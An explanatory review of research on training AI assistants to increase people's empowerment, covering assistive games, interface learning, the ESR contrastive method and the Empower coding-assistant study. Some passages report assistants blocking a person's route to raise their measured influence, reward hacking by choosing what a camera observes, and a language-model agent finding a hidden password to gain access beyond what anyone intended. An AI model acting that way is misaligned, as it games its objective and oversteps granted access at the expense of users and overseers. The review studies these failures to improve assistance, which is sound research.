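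In a game of tag, three assistants trained to widen a leader's options protected the leader from pursuers better than assistants trained on the leader's reward. The researchers think this is because the reward came only when a pursuer caught the leader, while the measure of choice gave feedback at every step. If so, the result shows that choice was easier to learn from, not that it better described what the leader wanted.

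The researchers also ran two smaller tests on a grid, using discrete and entropic choice over 1, 3 or 12 steps. In the first, the leader could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. In the second, the door was always open and the apple was in a dead end, so the assistant only had to stay out of the way. Assistants that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choice succeeded in both. With a short horizon, however, an assistant could block the entrance to the dead end to keep the leader out of a place with few options, even though the apple was there.

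For comparison, they ran Du and colleagues' method with the same three horizons, and none passed both tests. With a horizon of 1, it left the dead end clear but didn't open the door. With 3, it opened the door but blocked the dead end. With 12, it failed both tests. An assistant rewarded when the leader got the apple always succeeded.

### Making commands easier to use

Scrambling the keys on a keyboard doesn't lower a person's empowerment, since every letter is still available. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, looked for a measure that would also reward an interface for being intuitive. They had in mind people who control a computer or a robot through signals such as eye movements, when nobody knows how those signals should map to actions. They assumed that people give less random commands when an interface makes sense to them, and they scored interfaces by

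I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

where x is the person's command and s and s′ are the states before and after it. The first term on the left is high when the situation largely determines which command she gives, and the second when her command changes what happens next.

A drop in one part can be offset by a rise in the other, though. Suppose a light tells a woman which of two rooms to enter, each equally often, and each room has its own reliable button. If she always presses the right button, the two parts are 1 and 0 bits. If confusing labels make her press the wrong one 10 per cent of the time, they are 0.53 and 0.47 bits. The total is 1 bit either way, because the room she enters always shows which button she pressed. So the score has to be tested on real interfaces to see whether it picks out the usable ones.

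Reddy and colleagues first compared the score with true task performance in 540,000 recorded time steps of eye-controlled typing, simulated robot arms, and Lunar Lander. The score predicted performance in four of the five datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

In one of the Lunar Lander sets, the correlation was strongly negative at first. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced her influence over the next moment but increased it later in the round. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured her effect on the end of the round. But they discovered this by checking against the true rewards, and they name the choice of time scale as the main limit on how widely the method applies.

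They then trained interfaces from scratch. Twelve people moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose direction the computer had rotated by an unknown angle. The method tried up to 30 angles, for ten rounds each, and used the scores to choose the next angle. In under half an hour, people were reaching targets much faster than with random rotations. Across people and interfaces, the score and performance had a rank correlation of 0.87. This may be partly because people with a bad rotation often got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands have the same effect.

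The method tended to settle on either an ordinary mouse or one that moved the cursor in the opposite direction. Both preserve all the information in the person's commands, and the researchers report that people found the reversed mouse easy to learn. Still, most people would presumably prefer the ordinary one.

In a harder test, the only participant was the paper's first author, who played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 rounds, the interface let him avoid most crashes and land occasionally. It had found some workable gestures that would have been hard to design in advance, such as touching the index finger to the thumb to fire the right thruster.

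### Simulators, short horizons and set goals

Du and colleagues' assistant could estimate a person's options only by trying many actions from the same starting point, including ones the person never took. A simulator can return to that point as often as needed, but a robot in a real storeroom can't. The game companion had a similar advantage because it could work out the consequences of each move from the rules.

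Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided the simulator in principle, but predicting where the leader would be many steps later took too much computation in their two larger games. In those games they used immediate choice, which looks only one step ahead, and calculated it directly from the leader's policy. An assistant for a real person would have to estimate that policy from her behaviour. Reddy and colleagues needed no simulator, but testing each interface took up a person's time, so their largest one had only eight adjustable numbers.

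All the tests with real people also gave them a goal, such as landing between the flags or moving a cursor to a target. This made success easy to measure, but the tests can't show whether people with their own plans would want this kind of help, or would accept a slower route in exchange for more options. Du and colleagues also didn't report how well their 20 participants landed without a copilot, so the study can't show how much either copilot improved on flying alone. In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested a replacement for their method and found that the original failed on larger tasks.

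## How does contrastive learning make empowerment trainable?

Contrastive learning estimates a person's influence from a record of what she did and what happened afterwards, so the assistant no longer needs a simulator. A neural network is shown the state that actually followed a moment in the record, mixed in with random states, and learns to pick it out. If knowing her action makes the right state easier to pick, her action had an effect. The assistant's reward is the size of that improvement.

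Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed this method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. A successor representation is a summary of which states are likely to follow the current one. They also changed the assistant's objective from maximising the influence a person could have to maximising the influence she has when she acts as usual.

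### Effective empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues' measure covers a whole sequence of actions, while ESR measures the person's effective empowerment, which is how much her next action affects later states when she follows her usual policy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a one-step version "on-policy empowerment".

ESR samples a future state, s⁺, by starting at a moment in the record and moving forward, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. The number of steps varies. If γ is 0.9, the average is ten, and about 12 per cent of samples come from more than 20 steps ahead. A locked door at the far end of a corridor therefore affects the estimate, but less than a nearby one does.

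In a given state s, the influence of the person's action a is

I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

The fraction compares the later state's probability with and without knowledge of her action.

Suppose a woman presses one of two buttons, each half the time. The left button opens the left door 80 per cent of the time and the right door otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. To someone who hasn't seen the press, each door has a probability of 0.5. If she presses left and the left door opens, the log-ratio is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68. If the right door opens, it is log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32. Her influence is the average:

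0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits

If a robot repairs both buttons, her influence rises to 1 bit.

The full objective adds up this influence over time:

E = average of Σ γᵗ·I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

The sum gives the robot a reason to move a crate now even if the woman won't reach it for several steps.

Myers and colleagues also describe the objective geometrically. If there are three possible later states, any set of probabilities for them is a point in a triangle. Each action the person could take gives one point, and together the points mark out a shape. Empowering her means making this shape larger, so that her different actions lead to futures that differ more. The paper states that the mutual information equals the distance from the average future to the furthest point. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio for a single action.

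That is true only if she chooses her actions with the probabilities that maximise the mutual information. For any other policy, the mutual information is the average distance, weighted by how often she takes each action. When she presses the two faulty buttons equally often, both distances are 0.28 bits, so the average equals the largest. If she presses left nine times in ten, the distances are 0.01 bits for left and 0.92 for right, and the mutual information is only about 0.10. The mistake doesn't affect the training method, because ESR's reward estimates the average.

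### Why a person's habits matter

Measuring what a person actually does can stop an assistant from giving her controls she has no use for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person control of either a board of seven switches, which is irrelevant to all her goals, or the routes to her four possible goals. Over three steps, her empowerment is 9 bits with the board and about 3.7 bits with the routes, so a robot that maximised it would choose the board. But a person who only pursues her goal never touches the switches. If each goal is equally likely, her actual behaviour gives her 0 bits of influence with the board and 2 bits with the routes.

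However, effective empowerment also depends on how predictable the person is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the information in her actions has two parts: what the actions reveal about her goal, and any randomness in how she pursues it. If the robot already knows her goal and she pursues it without randomness, both parts are zero, no matter how much control she has.

This can reward a robot for getting in the way, as immediate choice did. Suppose the woman at the fork always wants the east door, with β = 10 as before. If γ is 0.9 and she stays at the door once she arrives, her turn gives her 0.23 bits of influence over the sampled state. If the robot blocks the short route, her influence rises to 0.61 bits, so the robot gets a larger reward at the fork for making her walk further.

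The incentive reverses if her goals vary. If she wants each door equally often and the robot can't tell which one she wants, her turn gives her 0.82 bits while the short routes are open. Blocking them so that every route takes ten steps lowers this to 0.61 bits. An assistant should therefore learn better behaviour from someone who has varied goals than from someone who always does the same thing.

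The estimate can also miss needs that a person no longer acts on. If a door has always been locked, the woman may have stopped trying it, so the record would contain no sign that unlocking it would help her. The estimate could rise only after the robot unlocked the door by chance and she noticed.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two measures in 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. The simulated person wanted each outcome equally often and took the action most likely to lead to it. Her empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, and the influence she used averaged 0.50. When the situations were divided into groups of 50, the same situation scored highest on both measures in 58 per cent of groups. When the top situations differed, the difference was usually small. The situation where she used the most influence was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.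 But she might want any of the outcomes in this simulation, so the simulation contained nothing like the useless switches.

### Matching moments to what followed

Calculating effective empowerment directly requires the probability of every later state, with and without knowledge of the person's action. As with exact empowerment, this is practical only for small problems. But the formula uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, which a network can learn by comparing examples.

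ESR learns three representations, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, normally 100 of them:

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the current state, the robot's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the current state and the robot's action, without the person's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The method scores how well a present moment and a later state fit together by taking the inner product of their representations, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

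For training, it takes N moments from the record and samples one later state for each. This gives N true pairs, and every other combination of a moment with a later state serves as a false pair. Training then maximises the sum, over all N moments, of

log [ exp(φᵢ·ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φᵢ·ψⱼ) ] + log [ exp(φᵢ·ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ·ψᵢ) ]

The first term is the log probability that the network assigns to the correct later state, given moment i and all N later states as candidates. The second term is the log probability that it assigns to the correct starting moment, given the later state and all N moments as candidates. ESR trains φ′ the same way.

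This is a symmetrised version of a training objective called InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced InfoNCE, shows that the probability the ideal network assigns to a candidate depends on how much more likely that candidate is in this context than in general. In the button example, suppose the woman presses left and the candidates are an open left door and an open right door, which are equally common in the record. The left door is the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, so the ideal network gives it odds of four to one. Dividing each door's probability after a left press by its overall probability gives the same odds, since 0.8/0.5 is 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 is 0.4.

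Dividing by a state's overall frequency is necessary because common states often appear among the random candidates too, so a network that simply favoured them would often pick the wrong one.

### Turning scores into a reward

After enough training, the two scores are approximately

φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ)·ψ(s⁺) = log P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − log P(s⁺) − log C₁

φ′(s, aᴿ)·ψ(s⁺) = log P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ) − log P(s⁺) − log C₂

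where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both contain log P(s⁺), the term for how common the later state is, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Apart from a constant, the difference is the log-ratio in the definition of effective empowerment, with the robot's action added as known information.

Suppose each open door makes up 1 per cent of the later states in the whole record. When the woman presses left and the left door opens, the first score is log₂(0.8/0.01), or 6.32, and the second is log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.64. The difference is 0.68, as in the direct calculation. When the right door opens, the scores are 4.32 and 5.64, and the difference is −1.32. The assistant's reward is this difference:

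r = (φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ))·ψ(s⁺)

A single reward can therefore be negative even when the woman has some control, and only the average measures her influence. Myers and colleagues tried to remove this noise by assuming that the values of ψ follow a bell curve, which let them calculate the average directly, but that version worked less well.

The whole method repeats four steps:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the method stores their actions and the states that follow.
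2. It samples moments and later states from this record and improves the three representations.
3. It uses the difference between the two scores as the assistant's reward.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, updates the assistant's policy.

These steps have to alternate because the effects of her actions change as the assistant changes. If the robot starts opening a door whenever she points at it, earlier records will be out of date because pointing did nothing when they were made.

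Including the robot's action in both representations makes the matching easier, because the network doesn't have to infer what the robot did. In a test without the action, the assistant learned less well, especially in grids with more blocks. But including the action also changes what the reward measures. Suppose the robot decides at random, at the moment the woman presses a button, which button opens which door. She can't choose a door, so her influence is 0 bits. But if we know what the robot did, her press determines which door opens, so ESR measures her influence as 1 bit.

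A robot that permanently swapped the results of a person's actions would be hard to detect, like the switch that always opens the wrong door. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an interface has a 90 per cent chance of taking a person to whichever of two goals she is pursuing. If it swaps the results and she doesn't adapt, she never reaches her goal, but the outcome still carries the same 0.9 bits of information about which goal she was pursuing.

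Myers and colleagues note that the leftover constant, log(C₂/C₁), doesn't affect which policy is best. This holds if every episode has the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount whatever the assistant does. If an episode ended when the person reached her goal, a positive constant would reward the assistant for delaying her.

The second half of the matching task, picking a moment for each later state, helps keep the leftover constant. If the network only had to pick a later state for each moment, it could add any amount to all of that moment's scores without changing its choice. In the second half, the same shift would make it less accurate.

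### Checking the estimates

Myers and colleagues tested the estimates indirectly, by checking whether an assistant trained on them helped. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested them directly in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They adapted the estimator to measure how much influence language-model agents have through their own actions, but did not train an assistant.

The estimates were tested in two games small enough to compute effective empowerment directly. In one, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes, and in the other it solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks move between three rods and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. The agents read a text description of each state and responded in text. Across 800 recorded games, the rank correlation between the estimated and directly computed values was between 0.80 and 0.94.

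The estimates also varied in sensible ways. An agent shut in by fixed boxes could only move between two squares, so its effective empowerment was very low. It was higher when the agent had an open route, and higher still when the agent could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the agent had more influence when the disks were spread across the rods than when they were all on one.

When Song and colleagues described the same state in different words, a method that counted states made much larger errors because it treated each description as a new state. The contrastive estimate stayed about as accurate as before. Counting would have a similar problem in an assistant with a camera, since two pictures of the same room are almost never identical.

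Song and colleagues use only the first half of the matching task. They warn that with imperfect training or too few random states for comparison, the leftover terms can bias the estimate. Their check also can't show how well the estimate remains accurate when an assistant learns from it. Training pushes an assistant towards whatever earns a high reward, including situations where the estimate is too high.

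### Moving blocks

Myers and colleagues first used the block-pushing grid from Du and colleagues' experiments, again with a simulated human. They tried it with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and trained each method 20 times. They compared ESR with four alternatives:

- AvE, Du and colleagues' method, which uses random simulated actions to estimate the person's options.
- Goal inference, which had access to a model of how the grid works.
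- Reward inference, which learned how valuable the person's actions appeared to be and worked out a reward from that.
- An assistant that moved at random.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached about the same reward, but ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, while AvE did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest grid.

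These results show that the estimate became more useful as the grid filled up, which was the main reason for developing it. They don't show that it works better than a good simulator in simple cases. In another test, an assistant that considered only the immediate reward did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9. This fits earlier findings that assistants with short horizons fail to give help that takes several moves to prepare.

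### Cooking soup

The second test used Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) describes their task as putting three onions in a pot, letting them cook, serving the soup in a dish and carrying it to the delivery area. The assistant learned from image-like input, which has far more possible states than the grid. Its partner was a simulated human, a network trained to copy recorded behaviour.

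The table shows the average scores in three kitchen layouts, with the reported margins.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest score in every layout. In Cramped Room, it scored more than twice as high as reward inference and almost 18 times as high as AvE. The random assistant also beat reward inference by 30 points and AvE by 64 in that layout. AvE did worse than random in all three layouts, although the difference in Coordination Ring is well within the margin of error. Reward inference narrowly beat random in Asymmetric Advantages and was about level with it in Coordination Ring.

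A random assistant sometimes helps by moving an onion to a useful place, and it rarely stands in the same spot for long. In a small kitchen, an assistant that has learned the wrong behaviour can be worse than a random one because it may block the same path or hold the same dish throughout the game. The low scores in Cramped Room therefore suggest that the two other methods learned behaviour that harms the task, and the small error margins suggest that the scores weren't due to bad luck in a few runs.

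AvE probably fails here because it relies on simulations of random actions. Someone who presses buttons at random will almost never collect three onions, wait for the soup and deliver it, so the simulations rarely show what a competent cook could do, and AvE has little incentive to help with soup. ESR learns from what the simulated human does, which includes making soup.

The random assistant is therefore the more informative comparison for ESR. A delivered soup earns 20 points in the standard scoring, which *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) also uses. If the scores in the table follow this rule, ESR's lead over the random assistant is about one extra soup per game in Cramped Room, roughly two every three games in Asymmetric Advantages, and one every eight games in Coordination Ring. Even with ESR, the pair in Coordination Ring would then have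 delivered less than half a soup per game on average.

These are useful gains, but much smaller than the comparison with AvE suggests. The results for ESR come from 15 training runs in Cramped Room and only five in Coordination Ring. The experiments also didn't include an assistant trained on the soup score, so it's unclear how much better an assistant that knew the true objective could have done.

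The table also doesn't show that reward inference is a poor approach in general. Myers and colleagues tested one way of recovering a reward from behaviour, and it may have failed because the simulated human's actions didn't fit its assumptions. AssistanceZero's later results suggest that inference can help even with a huge number of possible goals, although neither experiment compares AssistanceZero with ESR.

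One episode in Coordination Ring shows how ESR's objective can differ from the score. The assistant waited for the simulated human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues say it followed her lead because this increased the effect of her actions. Filling the other pot would probably have produced a soup sooner, which a person might prefer unless she had a reason to start a new pot.

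### What the method needs

ESR has to observe the person's actions as well as their results. In a game, the computer records every button press, but a household robot might see only that a cup has moved and would have to work out whether someone moved it on purpose. Myers and colleagues leave inferring people's actions to later work.

The assistant also learns on-policy, meaning by trial and error with its current behaviour. Each training run took five to ten hours of computing, even though the version of Overcooked used runs much faster than people play. Someone helping to train a robot in her own kitchen would put up with its early mistakes for far longer. She might also learn, get tired or change her routine during training, which would change the estimates again. The researchers acknowledge that real people may behave differently from their simulated human.

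The method also requires the person and the assistant to share the same state. If the assistant can limit what it observes, the paper warns, it could engage in reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a robot that estimates the woman's influence from its camera could earn more by pointing the camera at a lamp whose switch always works than at a doorway where other people keep getting in her way. Her measured influence would rise without the robot having helped her.

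Even a perfect estimate of empowerment wouldn't make the objective safe. Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and a person's average reward under certain assumptions, but they warn that the objective can conflict with goals that close off options, such as having a child.

The later *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) builds its training data entirely from records of what people wrote, which avoids learning by trial and error with a person. It replaces contrastive matching with a language model that estimates which parts of the text were predictable enough for an assistant to write.

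## Can empowerment train language-model assistants?

Researchers have trained a coding assistant with an objective based on empowerment, and most programmers who tried it preferred it to the same model without that training. But the training never measures a programmer's influence. It relies on the assumption that writing predictable text gives her little influence, so she loses little when the assistant writes it.

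*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (October 2025) introduces a method called Empower, which addresses a common annoyance with coding assistants. A programmer accepts a large block of suggested code, then has to fix the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Imitating expert programmers doesn't solve this, because the suggested code can be realistic and still solve a different problem from hers. The assistant could ask what she wants, but questions interrupt her work.

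### Where the assistant learns to stop

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they give a probability to each possible next token. Empower uses these probabilities to prepare training examples:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. For several tokens in a row, this means multiplying their probabilities.
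3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and no more.

Suppose a program contains the line "for i in range(n)" and the cut comes after "for i". The model might assign these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability of the token | Probability of the continuation so far |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| range | 0.90 | 0.86 |
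| ( | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| n | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write "in range(" and stop after three tokens. The programmer then decides how many times the loop runs.

In symbols, the method keeps the largest number of tokens i for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

so the threshold on the probability is 2^−η, and η = 0.32 gives 0.80. Because the probabilities multiply, a long run of easy tokens also reaches the limit. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the continuation ends after 22 of them, whether or not there is anything to decide at that point.

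The method needs no ratings and no record of which suggestions people accepted. It assumes that a programmer would accept a suggestion that matches what she was about to write. When she uses the assistant, it has no access to what she will write next, so it must already have learned from the examples where to stop.

In the experiments, the model that calculated the probabilities was given the code so far but not the problem it was meant to solve. The model could therefore predict tokens that almost any program would contain at that point, but not tokens that depended on the programmer's purpose. This lets the method leave many choices to her without estimating her goal. The assistant still does some guessing, because it is instructed to infer what she wants to write next from what she has already written.

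### From predictable text to influence

The argument that connects this procedure to empowerment starts from the definition of mutual information. Let A be the next token the programmer writes, s the text so far and S⁺ the later text. Then

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s) ≤ H(A | s)

The left side is her effective empowerment for a single action, and it can't exceed the uncertainty about that action. If she writes one token 95 per cent of the time and another the rest of the time, the uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so her choice can't carry more information than that about what follows. An assistant that writes the usual token for her therefore takes away little of her influence on average.

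The bound doesn't work in the other direction. A programmer may be equally likely to name a variable i or j, and equally likely to sort a list in ascending or descending order. Each choice has 1 bit of uncertainty, and Empower stops at both, although only the sort order affects what the program does.

One defense of the method is that the outcome in the formula is text, and the finished text shows which name she picked. As long as she never deletes anything, H(A | S⁺, s) is then zero, and her influence exactly equals the uncertainty. But this counts every choice of wording as control over the future, in the same way that the agent that remembered all its past actions appeared equally empowered everywhere.

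Predictable choices can also matter a lot. Suppose a programmer usually needs "less than" in a certain comparison but needs "less than or equal to" 5 per cent of the time. Her average influence is small, but an assistant that always writes "less than" introduces a bug whenever she needs the other symbol. The assistant may also learn to complete common mistakes, because the researchers didn't remove programs that failed their tests from the training data.

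The derivation also sets the discount factor to zero, so it covers only her next action, whereas the contrastive method adds up influence over many steps. The paper's example of empowering assistance is writing a helper function. A good helper function can make a whole program easier to write, but Empower trains the assistant to write one only if the function's text is predictable.

In practice, Empower trains an assistant to stop when the next piece of text becomes hard to guess. Stopping there may well be useful to programmers, but the theory doesn't establish that it increases their influence.

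### Tests with a simulated programmer

The researchers tested Empower on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competitive programming problems. The language model Gemma-3-27B played the programmer. In each round, the assistant suggested code, and Gemma accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to 10 tokens itself. Gemma could also submit the program, and had at most 50 rounds per problem.

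The method is meant for text written by people, but the training programs came from Gemma, the same simulated programmer that the assistants later helped. Gemma had written them while attempting 4,138 questions from the programming site Codeforces. For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on the next 10 or 20 tokens of those programs, regardless of where that ended. They also tested the original models, with and without a limit of 10 tokens per suggestion.

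The table gives the share of problems solved, with the share of suggestions that Gemma accepted in brackets.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% (67%) | 17.8% (63%) | 17.0% (66%) |
| Next 20 tokens | 7.0% (23%) | 8.6% (30%) | 8.8% (38%) |
| Next 10 tokens | 6.2% (27%) | 10.1% (37%) | 10.1% (46%) |
| None, limit of 10 tokens | 6.4% (65%) | 9.0% (58%) | 6.2% (53%) |
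| None, no limit | 6.4% (38%) | 9.2% (40%) | 8.6% (31%) |

Standard errors for the share solved are between 1 and 2 percentage points, so Empower's lead is clear for all three models. The most useful comparison is with the assistants trained on fixed-length examples, because they learned from the same programs as Empower's assistants and differed only in where the examples ended.

Empower's lead was less consistent when another model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the training programs and played the programmer. The Llama assistant then solved 28.2 per cent of the problems with Empower and 17.0 per cent without training. But Qwen3-8B solved 21.8 per cent with Empower and 19.8 per cent with no training and the 10-token limit, a difference too small to show which is better. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over a supervised baseline. In the detailed results, Empower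 beats training on the next 20 tokens by about that much only for the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer. Across the three assistants, the average improvement over that baseline is about 117 per cent with Gemma as the programmer and 98 per cent with Llama.

Success and acceptance can both mislead. A programmer may solve a problem despite a useless assistant, or accept code that looks right and contains a bug. The researchers therefore introduced the discounted pass rate, which also counts the programmer's effort. An incorrect program scores 0, and a correct one scores

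0.999^(0.1·R + 0.5·W)

where R is the number of suggested tokens she has to read and W is the number she writes herself. The weights treat writing a token as five times as hard as checking one. If she reads 200 tokens and writes 100, a correct program scores about 0.93. If she has to read 1,000 and write 100, it scores 0.86, the same as if she had written 300 tokens with no suggestions at all.

Empower had the highest discounted pass rate for every assistant. With Gemma as the programmer, the Llama assistant scored 0.150 with Empower and 0.055 without training. Dividing these figures by the share of problems solved gives the average score of a correct program, which is about 0.85 with Empower and 0.86 without training. So almost all of the gain came from solving more problems rather than from less work per solved problem. The extra problems may have been harder, which would hide some of the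 reduction in work.

The test favoured assistants that stop early, because Gemma couldn't change code that was already in the program and one bad suggestion could ruin an attempt. The researchers also didn't report how many problems Gemma solved without an assistant, so the results rank the assistants but can't show that any of them was better than no assistant.

### Eighteen programmers

The researchers then compared two versions of the Llama assistant in a study with 18 people. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the original model with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then continued on the same problem with each assistant for up to 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random,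 and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| Result | Empower | Original model, limit of 20 tokens | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would most enjoy using | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.012 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 | – |
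| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | – |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower. The p-value matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.03, which is still reasonably good evidence for such a small study. The difference in relevance could easily be chance. The very small p-value for acceptance is about what a test would give if it treated all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent, but suggestions to the same person are not independent.

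Empower compares less well on totals than on rates. On average, each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the original model's, and the original model's suggestions were nearly twice as long. If accepted suggestions were about as long as the rest, people deleted 22 per cent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 per cent of what they accepted from the original model. So Empower probably contributed less code, and people may have corrected a larger share of it. It clearly reduced the amount of text on the screen, from about 27,000 characters per person to about 9,000. That alone might make an assistant more pleasant to use when people reject more than nine suggestions in ten.

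The participants also used a much less cautious version of Empower than the one in the simulated tests. In a small pilot, people tended to prefer η = 4, which lowers the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.06. In the loop example, this version would have continued past the 40 per cent token and chosen how many times the loop runs. It could make three fifty-fifty choices in a row before stopping. People's preference for this assistant therefore doesn't show that they want one that stops at the first real decision.

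Shorter suggestions could explain much of the study's results, because the study had no untrained assistant with equally short suggestions. The simulated test suggests that shorter suggestions are accepted more often but don't help solve more problems. Limiting the untrained Llama assistant's suggestions to 10 tokens raised acceptance from 38 to 65 per cent, almost as high as with Empower, but the share of problems solved stayed at 6.4 per cent.

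Confidence is harder to rule out as the explanation, since the method selects for it directly. The missing comparison is with a model that has no special training and stops as soon as the probability of its own suggestion falls below the threshold. If that worked equally well, programmers could get the same help without training the model further, and there would be less reason to attribute the benefit to empowerment.

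The study also didn't report whether people solved their problem more often or faster with either assistant. Participants had already spent up to 25 minutes on the same problem, so many of them probably knew what they wanted to write, which is when completing predictable text helps most. Gemma, which simulated the programmer, accepted 67 per cent of the Llama assistant's suggestions after Empower training, while real programmers accepted 8 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the different thresholds, but Gemma also had instructions to accept anything that didn't introduce a bug and either helped or improved the code.

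### Measuring a language model's own influence

Empower avoids estimating mutual information, but Song and colleagues adapted a contrastive estimate of it to measure the influence of language-model agents. They used it to test whether an agent with more effective empowerment earns more reward on average across many tasks. If so, developers could judge an agent's general ability without writing a test for each task.

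In two small games, effective empowerment and reward mostly rose and fell together. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents remember their last three steps increased it.

The next two test settings were more realistic. In WebArena, agents use copies of real websites for tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents use software tools to look up information and make changes.

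| Setting | What Song and colleagues compared | Relation between influence and reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit, shop administration | 4 models on each site | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | 4 models | None |
| WebArena: all sites together | 16 pairs of model and site | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | 3 sizes of one model | Same order |
| τ-bench: retail | 3 sizes of one model | Reversed |
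| τ-bench: both together | 6 pairs of model and domain | Rank correlation of 0.71 |

The strong correlations come from very few models, and a correlation of 0.39 across 16 pairs could be due to chance. Still, empowerment correlated with reward better than simpler measures did, such as how evenly an agent spread its visits across states, which had a correlation of −0.71 with reward in τ-bench.

The retail, Reddit and shopping tasks were exceptions. In the retail tasks, where no model passed more than 7 per cent, the smaller models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and the estimator counted this variety as influence. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the test environment for outside websites in about 40 per cent of its attempts, which raised its empowerment score even though it was failing the tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that better control of the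 website didn't help in the shopping tasks because the obstacle was numerical reasoning.

All of these figures measure the agent's influence on its surroundings, not the user's. The difference is clearest in an experiment where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. One version of GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated influence averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and slightly less than zero when it typed invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't. Song and colleagues propose using such jumps in estimated influence to detect agents that gain more access than anyone intended. An assistant trained to maximise this estimate would have a reason to look for passwords, whether or not that helped its user.

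To measure the user's influence instead, the estimator would need to treat the user's messages as the actions and whatever she wants to change as the outcomes. It would then be subject to the same errors. For example, a user who received a different useless reply to every request might appear to have a lot of control.

### Training objectives in 2026

Several papers from 2026 use related ideas in training, but none trains a language model to increase an estimate of its user's influence. One reason, according to *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026), is that developers can't apply empowerment directly to language models, because the models train without an environment that changes in response to their actions. Empower avoids this problem by treating the text as the environment and the next piece of text as the action. This works better for code completion than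 for an assistant whose advice affects someone's life outside the conversation.

A reward involving mutual information need not be empowering either. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) trains language-model agents partly on their own judgements of their past actions. The paper relates this reward to minimising the mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens afterwards, whereas empowerment would increase it.

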